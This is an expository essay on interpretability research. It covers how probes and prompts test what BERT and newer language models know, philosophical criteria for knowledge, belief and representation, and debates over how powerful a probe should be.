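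So the basic prompt understates what BERT can produce. This is good evidence against the claim that BERT lacks the information, but much weaker evidence against the claim that its knowledge isn't systematic, because systematic knowledge would not score anywhere from 16% to 52% depending on the wording. Hanna and Mareček did not test the plural, because BERT's vocabulary splits many plural category names into pieces. They don't claim that BERT fully understands the relation. For city names, the "such as" prompt often produced "few", as in "a few, such as Minneapolis", and they could not tell whether BERT understood the relation or had memorised pairs.

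The trained probe's failure on new categories may also have another explanation. All the nouns came from nine categories, so the probe had few examples of what a category is. It could do well in training by learning to recognise birds, insects and so on separately, without learning the general relation. Of its errors, 79% were false alarms, which would fit a probe that resorts to detecting whether two words are related at all.

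Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, drew their pairs from across WordNet's nouns, and their probe scored 72.6%, where chance is again 50%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Lin and Ng sampled their wrong pairs at random, which makes them easier to reject, and they describe no step to keep the test categories out of training. They were mainly interested in logical consistency. For example, if a humanoid is an automaton and an automaton is an artifact, then a humanoid is an artifact. When the probe got the first two steps right, it got the conclusion right 82.4% of the time. Lin and Ng concluded from the shortfall that BERT's predictions aren't always logically consistent.

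Their probe may be responsible for part of that shortfall. It is a nearest-neighbour classifier: it finds the training pair closest to the test pair and copies its label. If a and c are the activations for the two test words, and a′ and c′ those for a training pair, the squared distance between the pairs is

‖a − a′‖² + ‖c − c′‖²

The formula compares a with a′ and c with c′, but never a with c. The probe therefore can't test whether a humanoid is a kind of artifact, only whether the pair resembles those it was trained on. Lin and Ng chose such a simple probe so that it would measure BERT's knowledge rather than what the probe itself had learned. This makes its successes more convincing, although its failures are hard to interpret.

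### How consistent newer models are

Models much newer than BERT still give inconsistent answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, each worded in several ways. They used a language model to write the paraphrases and two automatic checks to reject any that changed the meaning. People who judged about 1,250 of the resulting pairs agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92–98% of cases. The researchers also turned off random sampling, so any difference in the answers had to come from the wording.

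GPT-4.1 correctly answered 38.3% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in their original wording. Using the most common grade for each question across all wordings gives 38.4%. For 29.7% of the questions, the model's answers to different wordings received different grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted), and some of these are cases in which it answered one version and declined another. The wording seems not to affect the average because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0%, but its grades still varied for 15.1% of the problems.

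Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but rewording still affected all of them. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but results from Calderon and colleagues suggest that the problem has persisted. For many of the facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded, the models failed at least one of four questions about the fact.

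A model's answer to a question can change when the question follows a sentence that has no bearing on the answer. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) added such sentences and measured how far the distribution of a model's answers shifted. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they remarked that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. Answers that shifted less were more likely to be right. Averaged over 16 models, the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones by this measure was .82 on SimpleQA but only .60 on high-school statistics.

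On that statistics test, newer models tended to be more consistent. This doesn't necessarily mean that their knowledge is more stable, since greater accuracy alone can raise consistency. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent, and proposes looking separately at pairs of answers that are both right, both wrong, or split. For a question with one right answer, only the pairs in which both are wrong are informative, because two right answers have to agree and a split pair has to disagree, but two wrong answers may do either.

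Changing the language is a harder test than changing the wording. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), 30 models answered the same everyday trivia questions in six languages, and their accuracy varied even across languages in their training data. Llama-3.1-8B scored about seven points lower outside English. Models with more than 20 billion parameters were more accurate overall, but the accuracy of several still varied noticeably between languages.

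### Tacit knowledge

These tests measure only behaviour. A model could pass them by memorising each wording of a fact separately, and most people would hesitate to call that knowing the fact. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) looks for a notion of knowledge that depends on what happens inside the model, and finds it in the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge.

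A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nothing in it states the rule, but some internal structure corresponding to the rule causes its behaviour. Tacit knowledge therefore lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. An expert system that looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in its database has explicit knowledge. A network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs may merely conform to a rule. Its behaviour might fit "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well, so we can't tell from its behaviour which rule, if either, it uses.

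Davies sets three constraints:

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must mean something. Sentences clearly do.
- **Causal systematicity.** A single internal mechanism must be behind all the answers that depend on the same fact. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" should both reach "Paris" through it.
- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs about the same fact must share some physical property that sends them to that mechanism.

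Davies himself thought that neural networks with distributed activations fail the last constraint. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the two have no shared property that could cause similar processing. Budding replies that the patterns need not be identical. Language models place words with similar meanings close together in activation space, and this closeness can lead to similar processing.

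Budding bases the case for causal systematicity on a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on the language model GPT-J. They corrupted an input about the Eiffel Tower's location until the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. They traced the fact to certain middle layers and edited the weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit carried over to most paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the edit should have changed only one of them.

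Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the model work about as well, so the tracing may not have located the mechanism. Chalmers (2025) also notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit seems to change only what the model uses to complete sentences that start with the tower, which is narrower than knowledge of where the tower is.

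The weakened third constraint also gives Budding's argument less support than it needs. Nearby activations make similar processing likely but can't guarantee it. "Car" and "cars" presumably have similar activations in BERT, yet it called one a vehicle and the other trees. Researchers have to demonstrate a shared mechanism case by case, by changing it and seeing which answers change. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge at all, since people can apply a belief to almost anything but use their tacit grasp of grammar mostly when forming sentences.

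### Four standards for belief

Belief is a more demanding notion. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the beliefs a probe reads from a model should be mostly true, at least on subjects where we expect the model to be right. Similarly, someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language starts by assuming that the speaker is right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, and leaves harder subjects, such as quantum computing, for later. Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found the model's beliefs, because the statements researchers can safely label as true are also easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners.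 The probe may be detecting one of those properties instead.

Coherence means that the beliefs fit together. A model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rephrasing a sentence should leave the belief unchanged. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model with coherent beliefs won't believe that it is both even and odd. Coherence isn't enough either, since "most Westerners believe this" can behave almost as consistently as "this is true".

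This standard applies to the internal state, whereas Ravichander and colleagues tested BERT's answers. A model might have one stable representation of the fact that robins are birds and still complete a sentence badly because the sentence's wording makes another word more likely.

Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is pragmatic. If a model encodes truth differently in every domain, it may still track truth piecemeal, but a probe trained on one subject will be useless for reading the model's beliefs about another. As weak evidence against uniformity, they cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that the direction in activation space that separates true from false statements about cities differs between positive and negated sentences. They also expect better decoding methods to make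 uniformity easier to find, so a failure to find it today may reflect the limits of current tools.

The last standard, use, requires the model to use the state as a belief when producing its output. This is harder to check for belief than for grammar. If someone edits the activation for "people" from plural to singular, the model should prefer "is" to "are". The effect of editing a belief is harder to predict because it depends on the model's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would produce quite different sentences.

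### Why beliefs are easier to probe than goals

Chalmers argues that to understand AI systems we need to read their propositional attitudes as well as their concepts. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. If we know only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, we cannot tell "kill humans" from "don't kill humans", and even the full proposition might be a goal, a prediction or a supposition. Chalmers's long-term aim is to keep a running record of a system's most important attitudes, which he calls thought logging.

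This version of the agent view doesn't depend on whether AI systems have minds. Chalmers allows for generalised attitudes that even a thermostat can have, such as representing that the temperature is 60 degrees while aiming for 70.

Researchers have already trained probes to read from a network playing the board game Othello whether a given square holds a black piece. The main obstacle to reading more propositions this way is that training a probe requires labels. These are available for a board game, but for a model discussing the real world, someone has to know which propositions are true. Ordinary probes also need separate training for each proposition. Feng and colleagues reduced this problem in 2024 by training one probe for names, one for countries and another to detect which name goes with which country. Together they can read propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only within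 a fixed format.

The need for labels also explains why probes suit beliefs better than goals. Beliefs are supposed to match the world, so researchers can label statements as true or false and hope that the model's beliefs mostly follow. But a model that wants to win a chess game may be losing it, so researchers can't infer the right label for its goal from the board. As Chalmers points out, they would need independent information about the model's goals, which is what the probe was meant to provide.

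If a model firmly believes something false, a probe that reads the belief correctly will be marked wrong against truth labels, while one that ignores the model and tracks the truth will be marked right. Herrmann and Levinstein hope to establish a method on true beliefs first and extend it to false ones later, but the extension will need support from evidence other than accuracy.

### When the answers disagree

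Chalmers suggests that a model has a true belief about something if it always answers correctly, and a false belief if it always gives the same wrong answer. If its answer changes with the wording of the prompt, he suggests that it makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief on the matter. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person neither quite believes something nor quite fails to believe it.

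That seems a fair description, but a network can lack a stable belief and still hold the information. Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs, which a network would keep in its weights, from active judgments, which would appear in its activations. People still believe that Paris is the capital of France when they are asleep. Similarly, a network's weights may hold something that a prompt fails to activate, and a probe would miss it because it reads only the activations for that prompt.

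Faghih and colleagues count a question as within a model's latent capability if the model answers at least one wording of it correctly, and within its reliable capability if it answers every wording correctly. In some cases, counting questions that a model failed in the original wording but answered correctly in another added 30 points to its score. They take this to mean that the model has the knowledge but retrieves it inconsistently.

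Both measures depend heavily on the number of wordings. If a model has probability p of answering any one wording correctly, and its answers are independent, then over k wordings

P(at least one right) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(all right) = pᵏ

Counting a model as knowing something if it answers correctly at least once in six tries overstates knowledge, because a model with no knowledge that guesses with a 30% chance of success will pass 88% of the time. Requiring all six answers to be correct understates knowledge, because a model that knows its subject but slips 5% of the time will pass only 74% of the time. These percentages assume that answers are independent, which real answers aren't, and lucky guesses are rarer on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, but the direction of each error is the same.

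Faghih and colleagues also had seven models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of them gave more correct answers, but for some models the main change was that they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1's results are better evidence that paraphrasing helps a model use knowledge it already has, though the effect is small. Its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, and its wrong ones hardly changed.

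Sometimes the way a test is scored misrepresents what a model knows. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) examines multiple-choice tests in English and Spanish that score each option by the probability the model assigns to its exact words. Scoring each option by its best paraphrase instead narrowed the gap between the languages, including in four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. It usually raised the lower score and reduced the higher one, so the original wording had understated the model's knowledge in one language and overstated it in the other.

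A fairer test of BERT on plurals would combine the two hypernym experiments. Researchers could use the prompt "___ such as robins", which follows Hanna and Mareček's best single-noun wording, and restrict BERT's answers to the nine plural categories that Ravichander and colleagues used. If BERT then chose "birds", the wording "robins are" would have caused the earlier failure. If it still failed with this and other natural plural wordings, the better explanation would be that it had never connected "robins" with "robin".

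## Representations defined by what the model does with them

A better prompt might show whether BERT connects "robins" with "robin", but it would not show whether an activation that a probe can read helps produce the answer. On the use view, an activation represents a property only if the downstream layers (those that take the activation as input) use the information it carries about that property. Suppose a researcher says that a model misjudged a sentence because it took a noun for a verb. This explanation refers to a state inside the model that affects the output, so it is false if there is no such state.

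### Vehicle and content

The use view comes from the philosophy of cognitive science, which distinguishes the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical thing that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. The vehicle of a street map is inked paper, and part of its content is that one street crosses another. In a neural network, the vehicle is an activation, and its content might be that the subject of the sentence is plural.

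According to Mace's *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, neuroscientists often define their vehicles loosely, as neurons, spikes or other patterns of activity. Researchers who study artificial networks can record and change every number in a vehicle, but they still need a way to decide what its content is. As Yetman points out, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Nobody uses the information about the ink to navigate, so the map does not represent it. Having some effect is not enough either, since a map used to soak up spilled milk would have the same effect whatever streets it showed.

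The philosopher Nicholas Shea develops this idea into a theory of content in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He defines a task function as an outcome that a system produces robustly and that evolution or learning has stabilised. On his account, a component represents a property if its state correlates with the property and this correlation helps to explain how the system performs its task function. The correlation must hold over a range of cases and for a single underlying reason, which rules out coincidences.

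Shea's account answers the earlier question of whether the number a is about the lamp or the light sensor's voltage. Suppose engineers trained the network to report whether the lamp is on. Its reports are usually right because a tracks whether the lamp is on, and the voltage matters only because it tracks this too. So a is about the lamp, and a is wrong when the sensor errs. If the engineers had trained the same network to test voltages, a would be about the voltage.

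Another philosopher, Frances Egan, objected that on this account content does not help explain what a system does. Each layer of a network responds to the numbers it receives, and would respond in the same way whatever they represented. Yetman gives a reason to keep content in the explanation, using Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by many different routes. A list of nerve and muscle events can explain one route, but each route needs a different list. The claim that the squirrel represents the feeder's location explains all the routes and predicts what the squirrel will do if someone blocks a branch. Content is therefore useful for prediction without being an extra cause alongside the nerve events. With a neural network, researchers can test the predictions by changing the vehicle.

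### Why decoding is not enough

Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind the decoder's dictum, the principle that decoding information from brain activity is strong evidence of what the activity represents. A classifier can tell two experimental conditions apart only if the activity carries information about the difference. If the brain represents things in patterns across many neurons, something in the brain must also be able to decode those patterns. Many neuroscientists add that a representation is a state that carries information in a format the rest of the brain can use. A neuron can add up weighted inputs, which is roughly what a linear classifier does, so a neuron should be able to decode whatever the classifier can. The reasoning therefore treats the classifier as a substitute for the brain's own decoder.

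Ritchie and colleagues reject this last step. A linear classifier may work like a neuron, but it will use any difference between the conditions, including differences the brain never uses. For example, most cells in visual area V5, or MT, respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in V1, the primary visual cortex, are sensitive to motion. Yet one brain-imaging study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5.

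The causal evidence for V5 is much stronger than the evidence from decoding. Pohl, Walker and colleagues recount in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2026) that stimulating V5 cells that respond most strongly to one direction of motion biases monkeys' reports towards that direction. Damaging the area in monkeys, or suppressing it with magnetic pulses in people, specifically impairs the perception of motion.

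Successful decoding may not show what format the information is in. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that recovered the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. The decoding worked because decimal maps onto binary, even though the two are different formats.

The best reply is to restrict the dictum to decoding that also predicts behaviour. In one experiment, people judged the shapes of objects while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Two regions contained information about the shape category, but only one region's information was stronger when people answered correctly. This is some evidence that the brain used the information in that region. Ritchie and colleagues accept this evidence but think it is too weak, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. For example, activity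 in V1 predicts whether someone is seeing a certain visual illusion, though V1 mainly encodes simple features such as orientation.

They propose a stricter link to behaviour, in which a psychological model predicts people's responses from the structure of the activity. In two studies, people categorised an object faster when its activity pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard model of decisions predicts. This is better evidence than the classifier's accuracy alone, but it is still a correlation. Pohl and colleagues describe a brain area that receives spillover from the area that drives the behaviour but has no effect on the behaviour. If the spillover preserved the distances between patterns, activity in the area receiving it would also predict reaction times.

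Probing an artificial network avoids some of these problems. Brain scans record blood-oxygen signals, which no neuron receives as input, so Roskies (2021), in *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging*, uses the term "proxy vehicles". A probe on a network receives exactly the numbers that the next layer receives. Yetman adds that if a small linear probe can decode a property, the much more complex downstream part of the network should be able to as well. But the downstream part's weights are already fixed, and it may not use the property, just as the toy network did not use b. Researchers have to change the activation to find out whether it does.

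### Harding's criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns these philosophical ideas into tests that use probes. The tests apply to a network performing a task, which Harding defines as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Her three criteria are Information (the activations carry information about the property), Use (the network uses that information to perform the task) and Misrepresentation (an activation could in principle represent the property incorrectly). Harding offers these criteria as building blocks that different theories of representation can adapt, not as a strict definition.

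The test for Information is an ordinary probing experiment. Harding argues that a probe's success on new inputs also shows that the correlation meets Shea's requirements, because a coincidental correlation would not hold on those inputs. The information belongs to the whole set of activations across the task's inputs. A single activation is like one message in an unknown code, which can't be understood without a way of decoding it.

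To test Use, researchers reduce the information that an activation carries about the property, leave everything else about the activation unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse. The difficulty is that they do not know how the downstream part decodes the information. They know every multiplication and addition it performs, but this does not tell them how it handles something like part of speech. Harding's solution is to treat probes as proxies, each of them a guess at how the downstream part could read the activation. An edit that turns the activation h into h′ has to make every plausible proxy less certain:

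H(g(h′)) > H(g(h)) for every successful probe g in the set of plausible proxies

Here g(h) is the set of probabilities that the probe assigns to the possible labels, and H is their entropy. H depends on how certain the probe is, not on whether its prediction is correct.

A probe stands in for the part of the model that uses the representation, so it has to resemble that part. Harding provisionally suggests that a plausible probe should be linear and that no smaller probe of the same kind should do equally well.

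Leaving everything else unchanged is also difficult, because one activation can carry information about many properties. Suppose that BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and prefers "waves" to "wave". Researchers edit the activation to remove information about which nouns are singular or plural, and BERT now rates the two verbs about equally. They might conclude that BERT was using the nouns' number. But if the edit also scrambled what the activation carried about the sentence's structure, BERT may have lost track of which noun was the subject. Harding therefore requires that probes for every other property Y make nearly the same predictions before and after the edit:

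KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(h′)) ≈ 0

The output must also get worse in a way that fits the removed property. If a model gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, removing information about number should bring them closer to 50% each. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its answer may be worse, but the probability of a singular verb is still 99%. If the output gets worse on inputs where number is irrelevant, the edit has probably disturbed something else.

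### When a model takes a noun for a verb

Misrepresenting a property is different from not representing it at all. A network can misrepresent a noun as a verb if its activations generally carry information about part of speech, but its downstream layers treat that noun's activation as they would treat a verb's. If the activations carry no such information, the network does not represent part of speech, so it cannot be wrong about it.

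In a hypothetical example from Harding, researchers have trained BERT further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." One possible explanation is that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes". To test this, the researchers edit an activation so that every plausible proxy moves towards the correct label, "noun", while the outputs of probes for other properties stay the same. If the explanation is right for that activation, the edit should raise the probability BERT assigns to the sentence being grammatical. If BERT instead rejected the sentence because "danced" rarely had an object in its training data, correcting the part of speech should not help.

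An invented activation with two entries, (−1, 2), shows how such an edit can work. One linear probe uses the first entry as its score for "noun", and another uses the sum of both entries as its score for "past tense". Each converts its score t into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

| Edit | Activation | Noun | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 2) | 27% | 73% |
| Add 2 to the first entry | (1, 2) | 73% | 95% |
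| Add 2 to the first entry, subtract 2 from the second | (1, 0) | 73% | 73% |
| Add 1 to the first entry, subtract 1 from the second | (0, 1) | 50% | 73% |

Adding 2 to the first entry corrects the part of speech but also raises the tense probe's confidence, so any improvement in the output could be due to tense. Subtracting 2 from the second entry as well keeps the tense probe at 73%. The last edit leaves the part-of-speech probe undecided, as the test for Use requires, although researchers would run that test on sentences the model had judged correctly. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, which gives more room for such edits, but they also have far more properties to hold fixed.

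Harding objects to the seemingly simpler method of copying in the activation from a similar sentence with an unmistakable noun, because it assumes that the network represents that noun correctly, which the researchers would first have to establish.

### Does a representation have to be able to be wrong?

Yetman's conditions for representation overlap with Information and Use but leave out Misrepresentation. Harding includes it because misrepresentation should help to explain failures, and Yetman replies that accuracy and success don't always go together. For example, a driver who keeps to Toronto's highways will do as well with a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly as with a perfect map.

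The example shows a limit of the test but doesn't refute Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible. Correcting the side streets would not help the highway driver, so by the test the map does not misrepresent them. Harding can accept this result, because on her account what a state represents depends on the task, and this task doesn't involve the side streets. Yetman also objects to that dependence, because having a map should help explain someone's trips between any two points in the city. Harding's narrower claim is enough to explain why BERT rejected a particular sentence, but researchers need something closer to Yetman's to predict how a model will behave on a new task.

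Yetman mainly asks whether language models process representations or only look up stored responses. A look-up table pairs each input with an output, so it has no answer for an input it does not contain. In one of Yetman's cases, researchers gave a GPT model sixty examples of colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had paired codes and names at random. When they shifted all the codes systematically, so that the model was unlikely to have seen the pairs in its training data, it scored 36%.

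The other case is a model trained on the moves of Othello games, without being told the rules or shown a board. Researchers retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible games. When they tested it on ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were still legal. This is strong evidence that the model isn't just using a look-up table, but Yetman does not think behaviour alone can establish that a system uses a representation. For example, a driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar starting point may have a map, or may just have turned right at every corner.

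Later researchers found that linear probes could read from the Othello model's activations whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held one of the opponent's. When they added a vector to the activations to flip a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the model uses the representation, because its output changed in the way we would expect if the representation encodes the board. Late in a game, however, the model often computed its next move before it had finished computing the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then. So a network may use a representation on some inputs and bypass it on others. The model is also much simpler than one trained on ordinary text, so the result shows that this kind of network can use representations, but not how often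 language models do.

### Measuring evidence for a representation

Pohl and colleagues approach the question through the kinds of evidence that neuroscientists already collect. They distinguish sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. If r is a neural response, s the feature it may represent and n some other feature, then

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

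invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. The earlier probe for subject number implies a sensitivity of at least 0.52. Specificity is the share of the response's variation that the feature accounts for. Invariance is 1 if the other feature makes no further difference to the response once the feature is known. Functionality means that the brain uses the response as information about the feature. This is a causal claim, so no formula based on correlations can establish it.

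In their example, a person decides whether to eat an apple while researchers look for a brain response that represents ripeness. Suppose they find a response that occurs only for red apples. If half the apples are ripe, and the ripe apples are exactly the red ones, the response's sensitivity and specificity to ripeness are both 1. If the researchers use a variety whose colour and ripeness are unrelated, the sensitivity to ripeness falls to 0. The invariance to colour is also 0, because colour still determines the response when ripeness is held fixed. The same response can therefore look like a perfect representation of ripeness or no representation of it, depending on the apples used.

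The measures also depend on how much of a network a researcher takes as the response. In the toy network, the hidden layer as a whole has a sensitivity of 1 to a, an invariance of 0 to b, and a specificity of only 0.5, because half its variation comes from b. The entry a by itself has a specificity of 1. The network does use a, so a low specificity is weak evidence against representation when the response is a whole layer that carries many properties.

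Pohl and colleagues do not say how high each measure should be, and they leave the definition of a representation to philosophers. They identify two purposes for decoding. A researcher who wants to measure how much information a response carries should use a flexible decoder, with precautions against overfitting, while one who wants to model how the brain reads the response has a reason to restrict the decoder, as Harding does with proxies.

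### Unknown readers and shared vehicles

Harding's tests depend on choosing the right probes as proxies, which Harding regards as an open problem. If the downstream part reads a property in a way that none of the probes do, an edit may leave the information available to it. The output then stays the same, and the researchers wrongly conclude that the network does not use the property. Harding recommends training many successful probes and checking the edit against all of them. This takes little compute because the network does not have to run again for each probe. Researchers can also set random entries of the activation to zero while training a probe, which makes the probe more likely to find every place where the activation holds the information.

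Adding more probes will not help if they all share a mistaken assumption. Suppose the toy network had further layers and used the property "exactly one of a and b is 1", which no linear probe can read perfectly. If only linear probes count as proxies and success means near-perfect prediction, there are no successful proxies. Every edit then trivially meets the condition of making all successful proxies less certain, so the test cannot show whether the network uses the property. Harding allows researchers to use nonlinear probes if they have reason to, but that reason has to come from other evidence about how the network works.

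A positive result can also mislead, because an edit that changes the output may have done so by altering some other property in the same activation. Researchers can control only for the properties they have thought of. Harding recommends controlling for as many as possible, including ones that experts or the model itself suggest, and making the smallest edit that works. Researchers can also compare the edit's side effects with those of random edits of the same size, and concentrate on inputs that have only one of two properties that usually occur together. These steps make an unnoticed side effect less likely but can't rule it out, and Harding accepts that the evidence for a representation is a matter of degree.

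Some properties may be impossible to separate. If the subject of every sentence in a task is also the first noun, for example, the subject and the first noun always have the same grammatical number. Probes trained for the two properties then receive identical labels, and no edit could change one probe's prediction without changing the other's. Harding argues that in some such cases it is indeterminate which property the activation represents. Researchers should be slow to reach that conclusion, since a failure to separate two properties may only mean that nobody has found the right experiment. Pohl and colleagues report that neuroscientists still disagree about whether certain cells in the parietal cortex represent the number of items a person sees or a mixture of number and size, even though experimenters design displays in which the two vary independently.

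Researchers could test the network on a new sentence, such as "Near the doors ___ a guard", where the first noun is plural and the subject is singular. If the network assigns a higher probability to "stand" than to "stands", it seems to have been relying on the first noun. Yetman could count this as evidence about what the activation represented in the original task too, because on Yetman's account a representation should explain behaviour beyond a single task. Harding ties representation to a fixed set of inputs, so on that account the new sentence belongs to a different task, and what the activation represents in the original task may remain indeterminate.

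## How powerful a probe should be

Harding provisionally restricts proxies to small linear probes, while Conneau and colleagues gave their probe a hidden layer. These choices reflect a disagreement about when information counts as being in a representation. If only a large, heavily trained probe can recover a property, some researchers conclude that the representation contained the property and weaker probes missed it, while others conclude that the probe learned to compute the property itself.

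*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an essay on one of the experiments below, gives the example of a camera. A researcher can train a network to classify a camera's pictures, but nobody would say that the camera has learned image classification. The same problem arises with any activations that preserve the whole input, because a complex enough probe with enough training data can recover from them anything that was recoverable from the input.

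### Random labels as a test of the probe

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. The probe received the activation for one word and assigned that word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

They then built a control task from the same sentences. For each distinct word, they drew a tag at random and gave it to every occurrence of that word. The tags are arbitrary, so ELMo cannot have learned them in its own training. A probe can learn them only by recognising each word from its activation and memorising its tag. It has to guess the tags of words that were not in its training data.

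Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. It also increased the number of weights from about 46,000 to over a million. Ten hidden units did almost as well on the real tags, so most of that capacity was unnecessary for the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to limit a probe's capacity, but it did not reliably make probes more selective.

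The choice is harder when the larger probe is clearly more accurate. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to predict which word each word depends on grammatically. A simple probe scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6, and one with a hidden layer scored 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might prefer the more accurate probe here, because the simple probe seems unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

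Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may be easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that a probe can use a word's identity to help predict its part of speech.

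If that is right, accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as the probe, and their own figures support this. The same kind of linear probe scored 65.2% on the random tags with ELMo's second layer, 71.2% with its first, and 75.7% with an untrained network. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, though a separate test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect that a probe is memorising, but weak evidence of how much memorising contributes to its score on the real task.

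Researchers still use the method, and they now fit the control to the specific shortcut that worries them. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied activations from a model's written reasoning into other runs and trained probes to predict which copies would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe might have learned only to recognise position. As one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUC of 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B. This is good evidence that the probes were detecting something besides position.

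### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should choose the best-performing probe, however complex it is. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property. A probe gives only a lower bound on this quantity, and better predictions tighten the bound.

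Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy because a probe can do well on new examples only if the activations carry information about the labels, so learning the task and finding the information are the same thing.

They also object to penalising memorisation, since people who learn a language have to memorise its words. The control task makes memorisation look worse than it is because it removes ambiguity. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The best possible solution to the control task is a lookup table with no trained weights, which gives each familiar word the tag it had in training and each new word the most common tag.

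Hewitt and Liang's multi-layer probe mistook names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for plurals more often than their linear probe did. They suspected that the larger probe was combining two separate cues, that the word is a name and that it looks plural, in a way that misrepresented ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe makes fewer errors overall and so is less likely to mislead. This reply is convincing if the aim is to measure information, but it doesn't address the worry that the probe combined the cues itself, which matters to anyone who wants to know how ELMo organises the information.

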